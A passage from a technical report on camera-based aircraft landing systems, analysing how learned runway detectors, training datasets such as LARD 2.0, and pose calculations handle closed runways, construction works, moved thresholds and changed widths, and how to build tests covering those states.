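| | Balduzzi and colleagues | Bougacha and colleagues | Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the runway be open? | Yes, "active" | No condition | No condition |
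| Paint | Centreline and runway number clearly visible | Threshold stripes | Distinctive markings, such as threshold stripes and centreline |
| Distance before the threshold | 3,700 to 560 m | 6,000 to 280 m | 5,560 to 150 m |
| Light and weather | Day, visibility of 4 km or more | Good weather | Clear daylight, no fog or rain |

A temporarily closed runway usually keeps its paint, so it satisfies the paint conditions of all three ODDs. An open runway with a temporary threshold may have no stripes, which would put it outside two of them. A developer who adopted either of those two unchanged would leave many legitimate landings during works uncovered, while treating a closed runway as a normal case.

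Dario and colleagues add two relevant conditions. The runway must be fully visible, which, taken strictly, excludes a runway with a truck parked on it, since the truck hides some of the pavement. The aircraft must also be within the approach cone of only one runway. The cone extends 4° to either side, so on the centreline of one of two runways 300 m apart, an aircraft is in both cones until it is about 4.3 km out. Parallel runways, which played a part at Mexico City and Taipei, are therefore partly outside this ODD.

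An exclusion only helps if something checks for it in flight. Dario and colleagues built a runtime monitor for their ODD, but it checks only the approach cone, using the aircraft's position and attitude. They did not check the other three conditions because their image set records the airport, the runway, the aircraft's position and attitude, and an estimated time of day, but not weather or lighting. It also doesn't record whether the runway was open. Even with this one check, only 7,868 of 12,212 training images (64%) passed, and they discarded the rest.

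Balduzzi and colleagues go further than the other two groups and address closure in two places. Their description of supported runways requires that the system not mistake a closed runway, a taxiway or an access road for a usable runway. Their table of operating limits also allows the system to be used only on "active" runways. The first statement obliges the system to behave correctly when it meets a closed runway, while the second places closed runways outside the operating limits, where the developer promises nothing. The two are compatible only if some part of the system recognises that the limit has been crossed, and the report lists no function that does this. One monitoring function looks for images outside the expected range, but an image of a closed runway can be entirely ordinary.

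### Why a camera cannot always verify "active"

Part of the difficulty is that Balduzzi and colleagues do not define "active" in their table of terms. Pilots and controllers use the word for the runway currently in use for take-offs and landings, which excludes an open runway that the wind does not favour that day. The requirement about closed runways suggests that they meant "not closed". A specification should use that meaning and add the hours, the threshold in force and the declared distances.

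Even with a clear definition, the image may not show that a runway is closed. Northern Colorado's short runway closed each evening with its paint unchanged, and airports may leave out the cross for short closures. Where there is a cross, the system may have little time to detect it. With the 1,024-pixel camera from the previous section, the larger FAA cross becomes legible at about 750 m, and Daedalean's system stops giving guidance 0.3 nautical miles (556 m) before the threshold. At 121 knots the aircraft covers the distance between those points in about three seconds. A camera with four times as many pixels across would resolve the cross at about 2.5 km, less than four times as far because the line of sight is flatter further out. That leaves about half a minute if the software keeps the full resolution.

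Dario and colleagues point out that an image cannot always establish the properties of the wider system, so an ODD monitor usually needs data from other sensors as well. They take position from a satellite receiver and attitude from an inertial sensor. Runway status would come from a NOTAM or a controller instead of a sensor. The monitor could still check it with a simple rule, which is an advantage because, as Dario and colleagues note, engineers can verify and certify rule-based monitors.

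### What EASA asks of an ODD

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set out its expectations for machine learning in concept papers. Issue 02, *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, is not binding, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed. Applicants can use it until formal rules exist, and EASA may refer to it in individual certification projects. It covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that work in a team with one (Level 2), and its use cases include a visual landing system developed with Daedalean. EASA left Level 3, advanced automation, to a later document. Balduzzi and colleagues place pilot assistance at Level 1 and pilotless landing at Levels 2 to 3 of EASA's earlier scale, so pilotless landing, where a closed runway is most dangerous, is at least partly beyond Issue 02.

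EASA's definition, which Dario and colleagues quote, ties the ODD to the machine-learning component and gives environment, place and time of day as examples of its limits. The operational domain (OD) is a separate concept that applies to the whole system. EASA expects applicants to define the ODD's parameters, trace them to the OD where they correspond, and monitor in operation whether inputs stay within bounds.

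With this separation, "active" sensibly belongs in the OD, because whether a runway is open is a condition on the landing. The developer can then assign that condition to whichever part of the system receives NOTAMs. The runway detector's ODD can describe what affects the detector's performance, including fresh paint, missing stripes, crosses, new asphalt beside old, and machines on or beside the pavement. If the detector's ODD merely required an "active" runway, it would set a limit that the network has no means of checking.

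### The requirement

A little arithmetic shows why recognising crosses cannot carry the requirement alone. Let $q$ be the chance, per approach, that an aircraft heads for a closed runway because its crew or flight plan has the wrong information. As before, $m$ is the share of closures that have a cross and $s$ the chance that the camera recognises one. If every recognised cross leads to a go-around, the chance of being guided to a closed runway is

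$$P = q\,(1 - ms).$$

If 80% of closures are marked with crosses and the system recognises every cross, $P = 0.2q$. FAA guidance limits Catastrophic failures to about one per million flight hours for light single-engine aircraft and one per billion for airliners. At one approach per flight hour, $q$ would have to be below one in 200,000 for the light aircraft and one in 200 million for the airliner. Perfect recognition reduces $P$ by a factor of five, and the rest of the reduction has to come from good information about closures. The Melbourne take-offs do not give a value for $q$ on approach, but two crews missed the same kind of notice at one airport within eleven days, so one in 200 million is hard to believe for a process that relies on people reading NOTAMs.

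The requirement should therefore apply to the landing system as a whole. The system should guide an aircraft to a runway only while it has current information, from a source other than the image, confirming that the runway is open at the expected time of landing and showing where its threshold is and how much of it is available. If that information is missing, an aircraft without a pilot should not continue the approach using the image alone. With a pilot on board, the system might continue giving guidance if it clearly shows that the runway's status is unconfirmed, though how well pilots would act on such a message would need testing. If the system detects a cross on the selected runway, it should stop guidance or at least raise an alert, even if notices list the runway as open. This rule should allow for countries that put crosses on the closed part of a runway still in use.

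## What learned runway detectors do with a closed or altered runway

A landing system that gets its closure information from outside the image still depends on its runway detector. If the detector did not detect closed runways, it would add a second safeguard against landing on one. But if it also missed open runways with new paint or fresh pavement, it would fail during works, when other landing aids may be off. The published tests described below do not measure how detectors respond in either case.

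Bougacha and colleagues scored their detectors against 53,610 runway labels, but "runway" was the only class, so the scores do not separate closed runways from open ones. In *LARD*, Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2025) describe the first version of the same dataset, released in 2023, but do not explain why a few of its real images are classed as edge cases. The test flights described by Balduzzi and colleagues varied the descent angle, the sharpness of the turns and the light, but not the state of the runway, despite their requirement about closed runways. Companies may have run closure tests in private, and Daedalean, for one, has not disclosed its networks or training images.

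Without direct measurements, a developer has to predict a detector's behaviour from its training images. Bougacha and colleagues document their dataset, LARD 2.0, in enough detail for a developer to do this step by step.

### Building LARD 2.0

The team started with the 300 busiest airports in the world and dropped those with poor satellite pictures, which left 260 airports with close to 980 runways. Northern Colorado is unlikely to have been included because it has no scheduled airline flights.

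For each runway, a script picks 30 random camera positions inside the ODD, ten in each of three distance bands. Five programs then render images from the same positions. Three are virtual globes (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS), which lay satellite photographs over a terrain model, and two are flight simulators (X-Plane and Flight Simulator).

To label these images, the software needs the coordinates of each runway's corners. The public table that the team began with was not accurate enough, and the five programs place the same runway in slightly different spots. The team therefore measured the corners again in every program:

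1. A virtual camera above the middle of each threshold takes a picture looking straight down.
2. A person reviews the pictures and can discard any that show no runway or lack the threshold markings.
3. A separate detector, which the team trained on 500 hand-labelled examples, finds the threshold stripes and their two outer corners.
4. Software converts the corners from pixels to latitude and longitude.

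From then on the software labels the images automatically, without anyone having to look at them. For each approach image, it checks whether the aircraft is inside the approach cone of each runway that could be in view. If so, it uses the stored corners to draw a box around that runway. The box gets the class "runway" and a flag that records whether the aircraft's position is inside the ODD for that runway.

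In a second quality check, Bougacha and colleagues removed images taken from below the terrain and images of runways with implausible bumps or with missing or heavily degraded markings. Thirty images of each of 980 runways in each of five programs would make 147,000 images, and about 110,000 remain. Bing Maps lost the most images and has around 18,000 of a possible 29,400. They do not break the losses down by cause, so it is unknown how many of the lost images showed runways under repair.

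The team used about half of the airports for training and the rest for testing, so that no runway in the test had appeared in training.

### Which altered runways stay in the dataset

In LARD 2.0, the threshold stripes determine both whether a runway is included and where its corners are placed. The FAA's marking rules can therefore be used to roughly predict how the dataset treats a runway that the satellite photographed during a closure or works. The outcomes in the table are inferences from the procedure and have not been checked against the images.

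| State of the runway in the photograph | Threshold stripes | Probable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Temporarily closed, with a flat cross or none | Still there | Kept, labelled "runway" |
| Permanently closed | Removed | Discarded |
| One end closed, threshold relocated | Removed at the old threshold, not always repainted at the new one | Discarded |
| Machines parked on the pavement | Still there unless a machine covers them | Kept, labelled "runway" |
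| New pavement beside the old | Old stripes until crews repaint | Kept, with corners at the edges of the old stripes |

Discarding runways without stripes is reasonable because their corner labels would be wrong, but it removes open runways with missing or unusual paint, the examples that a detector for use during works needs most. Dividing the airports into two halves does not fix this, because both halves went through the same filter. A detector could therefore fail on every relocated threshold with little effect on its test score.

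LARD 2.0 has no field for whether a runway was open, so any image of a temporarily closed runway trains the network to treat a runway with a yellow cross over its numbers like any other. Such images are probably rare. If one runway in a hundred was closed on the day the satellite passed, each virtual globe would contain about ten closed runways, with up to 300 approach images of them in total. The network would have very few examples from which to learn what a cross looks like, and all of them would be labelled as ordinary runways.

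The satellite photographs in LARD 2.0 show the ground by day, so overnight closures would leave almost no trace in them. A network trained on LARD 2.0 also has practically no chance to learn the upright lighted cross, the closure marker that a camera can register from furthest away. Bing Maps and ArcGIS lay a flat photograph on the ground, so a cross photographed from directly above would be only a thin line in the rendered approach image. Google Earth adds some three-dimensional objects, but these are mainly the surrounding buildings. In the two simulators, a cross would appear only if the scenery's designer had put one there.

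### What the score of 0.97 covers

Bougacha and colleagues count a detection as correct if the detector's box overlaps the labelled box by at least a set percentage, calculated as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. The detector trained only on runways inside the ODD reached a mean average precision of 0.967 when the required overlap was 50%, and 0.812 when it was 75%. The 0.70 given earlier for the same detector is an average that includes much stricter overlap requirements.

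This is a good result for airports that were not in the training data, but it is not evidence that the detector handles closures well. Every closed runway in the test images is labelled "runway", so a detector scores higher by drawing a box around it than by leaving it unmarked. If one label in a hundred belonged to a closed runway, that would be about 540 of the 53,610. A detector that recognised all of them as closed and left them unmarked would score roughly 0.01 lower than one that could not tell the difference, so a developer using this benchmark to choose between them would pick the one that cannot recognise closures.

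The team's comparison of two detectors, described earlier, suggests that leaving closed runways unlabelled, so that training treats them as background, would only partly stop a detector from finding them. The first detector's training images included runways slightly outside the ODD, but without labels. In the test, it found 4,632 of 8,178 such runways (57%). The second detector, which was trained with labels for them, found 7,808 (95%).

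The comparison is imperfect because the runways on either side of the ODD's boundary look almost the same, while a closed runway may have a cross on it. From a few hundred metres, a cross is more distinctive than a small change in viewing angle. Further out, the flat cross covers only a pixel or two in an image of this size, so the network would have as little information to tell the runways apart as it had in the experiment. A detector trained in this way would probably still mark many closed runways for most of the approach.

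A detector may miss an open runway that looks unusual. The same team trained eleven detectors with identical settings on different mixtures of the five image sources. The detector trained on X-Plane alone did well on X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other four sources. Detectors trained on Bing Maps or ArcGIS did well on each other's images, since both sources use flat satellite photographs, but less well on images from Flight Simulator and Google Earth. The detector trained on all five sources had the best average score.

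The runways came from the same list throughout, so the drop in performance came from changes in texture, lighting and rendering. Construction works change a runway's appearance in other ways, such as dark new asphalt, pale patches where crews have scraped off paint, and yellow chevrons before the threshold. The experiment did not provide miss rates for any of these, but it showed that a detector can score well on familiar images and badly on a runway that a person would recognise at once. Mixing image sources improved performance, which is some reason to expect that adding images of works would help too.

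Bougacha and colleagues plan to use the simulators to vary clouds, weather, light and season. They do not list construction, although the simulators could presumably render it.

### Detectors trained on real flights

Real camera images also have a selection problem, because a video of a landing nearly always shows an open runway. The first LARD contains 103 hand-labelled frames from videos of real landings on 38 runways. Balduzzi and colleagues had far more material, over 200,000 annotated real images from 14 airports and 30,000 synthetic ones, but they also gathered the real images by flying approaches. Three data-collection flights in Florida, for instance, produced over 40 approaches with repeated touchdowns at two small airports. Unless a crew sets out to film a closed runway, such a collection will include one only if it lies near the runway in use.

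A rule on how to label closed runways would be easier to add to hand labelling than to the automatic method. Daedalean's annotators followed written requirements and spent about 20 seconds on each image, so such a rule would have added little work, though they would also have needed closure records.

A coverage analysis finds gaps only in the conditions that someone has listed, so it can miss a lack of closed runways in the data. Balduzzi and colleagues listed conditions including the aircraft's position, the sun, the weather, the season, the terrain, and the runway's length, width and type, but not whether the runway was closed or under repair. They divided the range of possible positions into 1,000 cells and found images in about 700 of them. Even if all 1,000 cells had contained images, the data might not have included any closures. The team recognised that some properties of a scene are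 hard to express as explicit parameters and suggested that developers would need more advanced techniques for those.

Partway through training, their second network, which extracts the runway's geometry from the crop, was much less accurate on unfamiliar runways. Its median error in the distance from the vanishing point to the threshold was 1.6 pixels on held-out images of runways in the training set, but 17.3 pixels on runways that the team had kept out of training. The network also estimates its own uncertainty. If that estimate is sound, about 68% of errors should fall within one standard deviation, but only 27% did for this distance on the excluded runways, so the network was overconfident there.

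These figures come from an intermediate stage of one development project, and longer training on more airports would probably improve them. In the test flights, the system also performed well on every approach to Runway 12R at Vero Beach, which was not in its training data, so an unfamiliar runway does not always cause errors. But construction works can make a runway unfamiliar even if the network trained on it a year earlier, and a low uncertainty estimate would then be weak evidence that the network's output is reliable.

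### False positives over Florida in 2021

The 2021 flights used an unfinished prototype, so their error rate is weak evidence about current detectors. It is still useful to know what the detector mistook for the target runway.

At Vero Beach, the crew flew four approaches to Runway 12L, which the networks had not trained on. On two of them, the detector found more than one runway, including a parallel one that came into view before the target. The system could not select the right one, its uncertainty rose very high, and it gave no guidance. The detector was correct to identify the parallel runway, so the failure was in choosing between the candidates. If construction works had closed one of the two, the detector would presumably still have found both.

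This situation should be common, because an airport with two or more runways can close one and keep using another, and Bougacha and colleagues report that such airports handle 80% of commercial air traffic. Balduzzi and colleagues intended a production version to show the pilot all the detected runways and ask for confirmation, but the pilot may have missed the NOTAM, as at Melbourne.

The river with two bridges is the odder case, because it has no centreline, numbers or stripes. The detector seems to have relied on the overall shape, a long strip with two ends. If that is typical, a cross or some missing paint would make little difference from a distance, and detectors would tend to find both closed runways and open ones with unfinished markings. A single brief event in a prototype is weak evidence for this, but a developer could easily test it by editing the markings out of some test images.

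The prototype flew without one of its planned safeguards, a check for inputs unlike the training data, because the team had not finished it. They later evaluated the version for the second network. Four copies of that network, each trained from a different random start, process the same crop. The check combines each copy's uncertainty estimate with the disagreement between the copies, and it rejects the crop if the total is too high. The team tested it on false detections collected in flight and on genuine runways from the validation images. At the chosen setting, recall was 0.964 and precision was 0.986, which appears to mean that the check kept 96% of the genuine runways and that almost 99% of the crops it kept showed a runway. The genuine runways it rejected were very far away, very close or hard to see.

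A check like this should reject most rivers. It would probably accept a closed runway, because the sides and ends are as clear as those of an open one, so the four copies would agree about them. The same limit applies to other monitors that judge a pose by its estimated uncertainty, such as the one Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) propose in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*.

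### Matching against stored pictures at NASA

An older NASA project recognised runways without a learned detector, aiming to warn crews who were about to land on the wrong runway or at the wrong airport. *Machine Vision for Airport Runway Identification*, by Schubert, Moore and colleagues, describes comparing live video with stored reference pictures of known runways, using a standard method for matching distinctive points between two images. The tests used 19 recorded approaches to nine runways, which *Machine Vision Identification of Airport Runways with Visible and Infrared Videos*, by Moore, Schubert and colleagues, also describes.

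Schubert and colleagues assumed a recent reference video, with "no major construction" since it was recorded. They did not test runways with obstacles on them. They expected the method to work despite small changes, such as traffic cones and signs, but to fail after large ones, such as new roads and buildings.

Their formula shows why small changes do no harm. Each stage of an approach has $k$ reference pictures, usually about four. The probability that the aircraft is at stage $e$ in video frame $t$ is

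$$P(e_t) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(1 - P(e\mid R_i)\,M_{i,t}\bigr),$$

where $P(e\mid R_i)$ is how strongly a match with reference picture $R_i$ points to that stage, and $M_{i,t}$ records whether the picture matches the current frame. A match raises the probability, and a failed match leaves it where it was. If each of four pictures has a weight of 0.8, four matches give 0.998 and two matches still give 0.96. Works could spoil half of the reference pictures and the system would remain almost certain of its location.

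That suits a system for locating an aircraft, but the system would also identify a closed runway correctly and with high confidence, since a cross and a row of barricades are about as small a change as the traffic cones. Moving vehicles had no discernible effect on the results either, so the method could not have warned of one on the runway.

### Equipment on the runway

For each runway, a detector outputs four numbers that fix the position and size of a box, and a confidence score. None of them changes in a predictable way if an excavator is standing on the pavement. In the first version of the LARD dataset, the runway fills between 20% and 80% of most boxes, because a box with upright sides around a slanting strip also includes the ground next to it. An excavator a short distance outside the runway's edge and one on the centreline can therefore both be inside the same box.

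Training on the LARD dataset does not teach a detector to recognise a closed or altered runway. Both versions compute their labels from stored corner coordinates, so a truck on the runway in the satellite photograph does not change the label. The first version also limits its task to fully visible runways.

The later stages of the system are no better placed. Daedalean's software enlarges the detector's box to three times its size and shrinks the result to 128 by 128 pixels, so the runway's own box takes up about 43 pixels of the width. On a runway 30 m wide, a truck 2.5 m wide near the threshold covers

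$$\frac{2.5}{30}\times\frac{128}{3}\approx 3.6\ \text{pixels}.$$

This figure hardly changes as the aircraft gets closer, because the crop is scaled to the runway. To find trucks, a system would have to search the full-resolution image.

Schubert and colleagues mention one earlier project on this problem. In 2009 Medioni and colleagues, at the University of Southern California and Honeywell, tracked runways in flight video and determined whether they were free of hazardous objects during the approach. They stabilised the images and then looked for differences between them. The method relies on the runway being flat, which lets software calculate from one view how the ground should look from another position. Anything that does not match the prediction may be an object.

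The size of the effect for a parked vehicle can be estimated. To a camera at height $H$ and ground distance $D$, the top of an object of height $z$ lines up with a point on the pavement behind the object, at a distance of

$$\Delta = \frac{zD}{H - z}.$$

Suppose a truck 3 m high is parked at the threshold and an aircraft is descending at 3° towards a point 300 m further on. The top of the truck lines up with pavement 52 m behind it when the aircraft is 3,000 m from that point, and 42 m behind it when the aircraft is 1,000 m away. The 10 m difference is evidence of the truck, but at such a shallow angle it amounts to about 0.8 of a pixel in the 1,024-pixel camera from the earlier example, and about three pixels in a 4,096-pixel one. If the truck is parked at the point the aircraft is heading for, the shift is only about a tenth of a pixel in the smaller image, because the viewing angle barely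 changes during the descent.

Comparing frames should work much better for a moving vehicle than for a parked one. Comparing the current image with an older picture of the empty runway would make a parked vehicle easier to find, but it would also pick up pavement changes from the works and many harmless differences. The remaining option is to train a detector on the vehicles themselves. From 1,000 m, a 10 m truck seen from the side covers about 9 by 3 pixels in the smaller image and 35 by 11 in the larger one, and only the larger size is enough to work with. Such a detector would need its own training images, with machines on and beside runways, and its own test results. A developer who has only a runway detector should make no claim about whether the runway is clear.

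## How a moved threshold or changed width corrupts the computed position

A landing system can compute a wrong position even when its detector marks the right runway and that runway is open. The camera image gives angles but not distances, so the system relies on runway measurements stored in its database, and construction works can make those measurements wrong.

### Height from the sides, distance from the threshold

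Take a camera on the extended centreline, looking level along the runway from a height $H$ above it. The runway's two sides appear as lines that meet at the vanishing point. If $\alpha$ is the angle between them in the image and $W$ is the runway's width, then

$$H = \frac{W}{2\tan(\alpha/2)}.$$

The threshold appears $b$ pixels below the vanishing point, and its distance follows from the height:

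$$D = \frac{fH}{b},$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. Daedalean's full calculation uses all six of its numbers to allow for bank, pitch and a sideways offset, but the dependence on width and threshold is the same. A wrong $W$ multiplies height and distance by the same factor. The ratio $H/D = b/f$, which gives the angle of the approach, contains no width at all. A wrong threshold changes the distance and leaves the height alone.

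Balduzzi and colleagues varied each of the six numbers over the range of positions their system covers and also found that altitude does not depend on the threshold. For an aircraft lined up within 1 km of the runway, they found distance, altitude and glide slope very robust to errors in all six. That result applies to small errors around the correct features, but a network that measures the wrong edge or the wrong threshold makes a much larger error.

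A system that gets its height $H$ from another instrument can compute its distance as $D = fH/b$ without using the runway width. *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023) describes a design that took height from the barometer because altitude estimates from the image were less reliable. A wrong width affects such a design less, but a moved threshold affects it as much as any other.

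### Corners matched to stored coordinates

Several recent designs use the runway's corners instead. The software looks for the aircraft position $p$ and rotation $R$ from which points with known coordinates $\xi_i$ would appear where the network found them, at $y_i$:

$$\arg\min_{(p,R)}\sum_i \bigl\|y_i - \mathrm{project}(\xi_i,(p,R))\bigr\|^2.$$

Engineers call the task of computing a camera's position from known points in its image the perspective-n-point problem. Valentin and colleagues use this approach and note that at low altitude, small errors in the image have a large effect on the computed position. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) solves the problem with the four runway corners and their surveyed coordinates. The width is no longer a separate input, but the distance between two stored corners sets the scale in the same way, and the stored length now matters too.

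*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) also computes the uncertainty of the resulting pose from the uncertainty of each detected corner. The calculation treats the stored coordinates as known values, so if the threshold has moved since they were recorded, the position can be wrong even when the computed uncertainty is small.

The two near corners of the runway leave the picture shortly before landing, so Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026), in *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, trained a detector that also marks five "keylines" on each runway: the left, right, near and far edges, and the centreline. They trained it on 6,730 real approach images from 95 airports and tested it on 683 images from ten others. Corners alone gave at least three accurate features in 71.3% of the test images, and corners and lines together did so in 99.3%. The team did not test whether the lines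 improve the computed position, and three features can be too few. For instance, the left edge, right edge and centreline alone do not determine the distance to the threshold.

The next table lists what each network measures and which works can alter it.

| Feature | Daedalean's network | Keyline detector | Altered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing point | Yes | Only implicitly, where the lines meet | Nothing, while the runway keeps its direction |
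| Left and right edges | As angles | As lines | Narrowing or widening |
| Centreline | No | As a line | A change of width on one side |
| Threshold | As a distance from the vanishing point | Near edge and two corners | A closed near end or a displaced threshold |
| Far end | No | Far edge and two corners | A closed far end |

Daedalean's six numbers would have stayed correct for an aircraft landing on Melbourne's Runway 34, where the works were at the far end. In a system that fits all four corners, the image would have conflicted with the database if the detector had marked the temporary end.

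### A threshold that moved 600 m

An aircraft on a 3° path that crosses the threshold at 50 ft (15.24 m) is heading for a point on the runway

$$\frac{15.24}{\tan 3^\circ} \approx 291\ \text{m}$$

past the threshold. Suppose works have moved the threshold 600 m along the runway and the system still uses the old one. The path then meets the ground $600 - 291 = 309$ m short of the new threshold, on pavement that may be closed or dug up. Aircraft normally level off just above the ground and touch down somewhat beyond that point, but a developer cannot count on that to cover 309 m.

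The wrong path runs parallel to the right one, about 31 m below it. Daedalean's system stops giving guidance 556 m before the threshold. If it used the old threshold, it would hand over to the pilot at a height of 44 m, at a point where the right path is at 76 m. The pilot would then have a little over a kilometre to notice the error before reaching the new threshold. In a pilotless aircraft, whatever guides the last part of the landing would start from the same error.

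After a smaller move of 150 m, the path still reaches usable runway, but it crosses the new threshold at about 7 m instead of 15 m. Steeper approaches have less margin because the path meets the ground closer to the old threshold. At 8°, the steepest angle in Daedalean's operating limits, the path meets the ground 108 m past the old threshold, so a 600 m move puts that point 492 m short of the new one.

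This error occurs only if the system steers by the old threshold. The network may mark that threshold in the image, or the software may work out the aircraft's position in airport coordinates, for example with help from satellite positioning, and then steer towards a stored threshold.

A corner-based system that detects the new threshold correctly but uses the old coordinates fails in a less obvious way. Suppose the database lists a runway as 2,400 by 45 m, its first 600 m are closed, and an aircraft is on the correct path at a height of 120 m, 2,000 m before the new threshold. With the 1,024-pixel camera from the earlier examples and the aircraft's attitude supplied by another sensor, the best fit to the four corners puts the aircraft about 2,390 m from the old threshold at a height of 145 m, when it is actually 1,400 m from that threshold at 120 m. The fit misses the detected corners by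 only about 1.7 pixels on average, because the errors in distance and height largely offset each other in the image.

The steering would still be nearly right at that moment. The false position lies about 4 m above a 3° path to the old aiming point, so the system would command a slight correction while the aircraft headed for the correct part of the runway. The guidance goes wrong when the software combines this position with one from a satellite receiver, because the satellite position would be correct and would pull the guidance back towards the old threshold.

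### A runway narrower than its database entry

Suppose the database lists a width of 45 m, but works have left a 30 m strip marked as usable, and the network measures the edges of that strip. An aircraft 1,000 m before the threshold on the correct approach path is 68 m above the runway, and the two sides of the strip meet in the image at about 25°. With $W = 45$, the formula gives a height of 101 m and a distance of 1,500 m, both about 50% too large.

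This error is almost impossible to detect from the approach angle. Balduzzi and colleagues measure one of their angles from a point 150 ft (46 m) past the threshold, and in this example that angle changes by about 0.05°. The outline that the system draws on the display would not reveal the error either, because it would match the marked strip.

The path would still be wrong, because the system overestimates distances by 50%. It aims for a point 291 m past the threshold, but that point would actually be only 194 m past it, and the aircraft would cross the threshold at about 10 m instead of 15 m. Daedalean's cut-off at 556 m would also come late, at a true distance of 371 m.

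The best evidence for this pattern comes from an approach to the 32 m wide runway 12R at Vero Beach, Florida. Balduzzi and colleagues reported that a slightly wrong database width made the computed position a little too near and too low, while the glide path angle stayed within 0.3° of the satellite reference. By the formula above, the stored width must have been too small. A 1 m error in the width of that runway shifts the computed distance by 3%, or about 94 m at 3 km. This was a single approach with a small width error, and the reference itself was uncertain by an assumed 10 m, so the flight supports the direction of the effect but is weak evidence about an error of 50%.

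Widening produces errors in the same direction as at Vero Beach. If part of Northern Colorado's runway opened at a width of 150 ft while a database still listed 100 ft, the system would put the aircraft at two-thirds of its true distance and height. The path would meet the ground 436 m past the threshold instead of 291 m, and the extra 145 m is about an eighth of the 1,143 m runway.

The result depends on which edges the network measures as well as on the database. For a 45 m runway of which 30 m is usable:

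| Edges measured in the image | Database lists 30 m | Database lists 45 m |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 m strip | Correct | Distance and height 1.5 times too large |
| The full 45 m | Distance and height two-thirds of the true values | Correct scale, old centreline |

In the bottom right case, every number is right for the old runway, but the aircraft can still be too far to one side of the usable strip. If all 15 m of closed pavement lie on one side, the old centreline is 7.5 m from the edge of the works and 7.5 m from the middle of the usable strip. Correcting only the database can make matters worse. If the network still measures the full pavement, entering the correct width of 30 m turns a sideways error into an error of scale.

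### Old and new markings together

During works, the camera can have two thresholds or two pairs of edges in view at once. How a network would respond to such an image depends partly on which features it relies on. Balduzzi and colleagues studied this reliance on three approaches, in the Czech Republic, Switzerland and Florida. They blurred one small square of the runway crop at a time and measured how far the computed pose moved. The pose was most sensitive to the runway's corners and lines and to the horizon. In a second test, blurring the whole runway nearly always raised the error much more than blurring the background. On the Swiss approach, the corners mattered less and the surroundings mattered more as the aircraft came closer.

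These tests did not include competing thresholds, but they give some reason to expect that a network would detect the old one rather than the new one at a distance. The pavement's long sides and outer corners still indicate the old end, while the new white bar covers a small fraction of a pixel row at 1,000 m in the example camera. A network trained on ordinary runways would probably mark the end of the pavement as the threshold for most of the approach. It might then switch to the new threshold once the bar and numbers become legible, and the estimated distance would jump by 600 m. Daedalean's filter combines each new estimate with the aircraft's predicted motion, so the jump could appear in the guidance as a gradual drift, which is harder for a pilot to recognise as a fault.

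A network may also place the threshold between the old and new ones. For each image, Daedalean's network outputs one best estimate and a spread around it, so it cannot express that the threshold is in one of two places. The system averages the estimates from four copies of the network. In the earlier example, 2,000 m from the new threshold, the old threshold is 76 pixels below the vanishing point and the new one is 53. If two copies located the old threshold and two located the new one, the average would be about 65 pixels. That would put the threshold some 350 m before the new one, where there are no threshold markings. The disagreement might lead the system's check for unfamiliar inputs to reject the image. But all four copies could also locate the old threshold, which is likely enough because they differ only in their random starting point.

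The choice can also arise earlier, during detection. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a system that keeps the runway detected with the highest confidence and calculates position from its corners. If such a detector drew one box around the whole pavement and another around the open part, the system would use the more familiar shape, probably the whole pavement.

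Adding a few images of moved thresholds to the training data may not be enough to teach a detector to locate them correctly. Fritsch and colleagues train their detector with a score that falls off steeply with distance. A predicted line that misses by a tenth of the runway's size in the image, at both ends, scores below 0.001 out of 1. They point out that very large errors therefore have little influence on training, which protects the network from bad labels. But a correctly labelled threshold 600 m along the pavement would also produce a very large error if the network had learned to place thresholds at the pavement's end, so the network could learn little from it. A developer using this kind of training would probably need many such images or have to give them extra weight.

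Uncertainty estimates that are well calibrated on ordinary approaches may not remain so during runway works. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* reports that its uncertainty estimates fit landing images well, and attributes this partly to the limited variation in how runways look and the few ambiguities about where the corners are. Works add both variation and ambiguity. A large mismatch between the measured shape and an up-to-date database entry might still serve as a warning, which a later section examines.

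## Building tests that include closures, works and moved thresholds

Existing runway datasets do not record whether a runway was open, so developers who want to know how a landing system behaves during works have to build their own test. It helps to start with a list of temporary runway states, because developers who start by rendering images tend to include whatever the simulator draws easily and may never notice what is missing.

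### From temporary states to data requirements

In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) developed a method for deriving a dataset from an ODD, with the first LARD as their example. They first describe the landing in terms of the approach cone and the markings the runway must have. They translate these into image properties, such as where in the picture the runway can appear, and experts add the visual features people use to recognise a runway. Finally, they require suitable data sources, complete coverage of the ODD, a distribution that matches the specified one, and accurate labels.

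The method follows a draft of ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for machine learning in aircraft that the European body EUROCAE and its American partner SAE International are writing together. Their 2025 briefing for the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA released a new version of its guidance, a concept paper, in June 2026. The new version also covers Level 3 systems, which probably brings more of pilotless landing within its scope.

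Cappi and colleagues sort visual features into four groups. If an object lacks any primary feature, it is not a runway of interest. Primary features include the four-sided shape, the clear edges, the aiming point, the threshold stripes and the runway number. Secondary features, such as tyre marks, the control tower and displaced thresholds, support a detection, but a detector must also work without them. Tertiary features, such as the colour of the surrounding fields, should have no influence. Quaternary features, such as cars on a motorway that a detector has mistaken for a runway, rule a detection out.

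This grouping needs changes to fit runway works. Aiming points and threshold stripes cannot be essential, because an open runway under works may have neither. A displaced threshold is optional for finding the runway but essential for the network that measures its geometry. A closure cross should not be a quaternary feature, because a closed runway is still a runway, and some countries put a cross on the closed part of a runway that is still in use. The cross should instead rule out the landing, and only when it applies to the part the aircraft would use.

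With those changes, the temporary states turn into a list of things to vary and outcomes to check:

| State | What the images must vary | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Whole runway closed | No cross, flat cross or lighted cross; runway lights on or off | Runway found; cross reported once legible |
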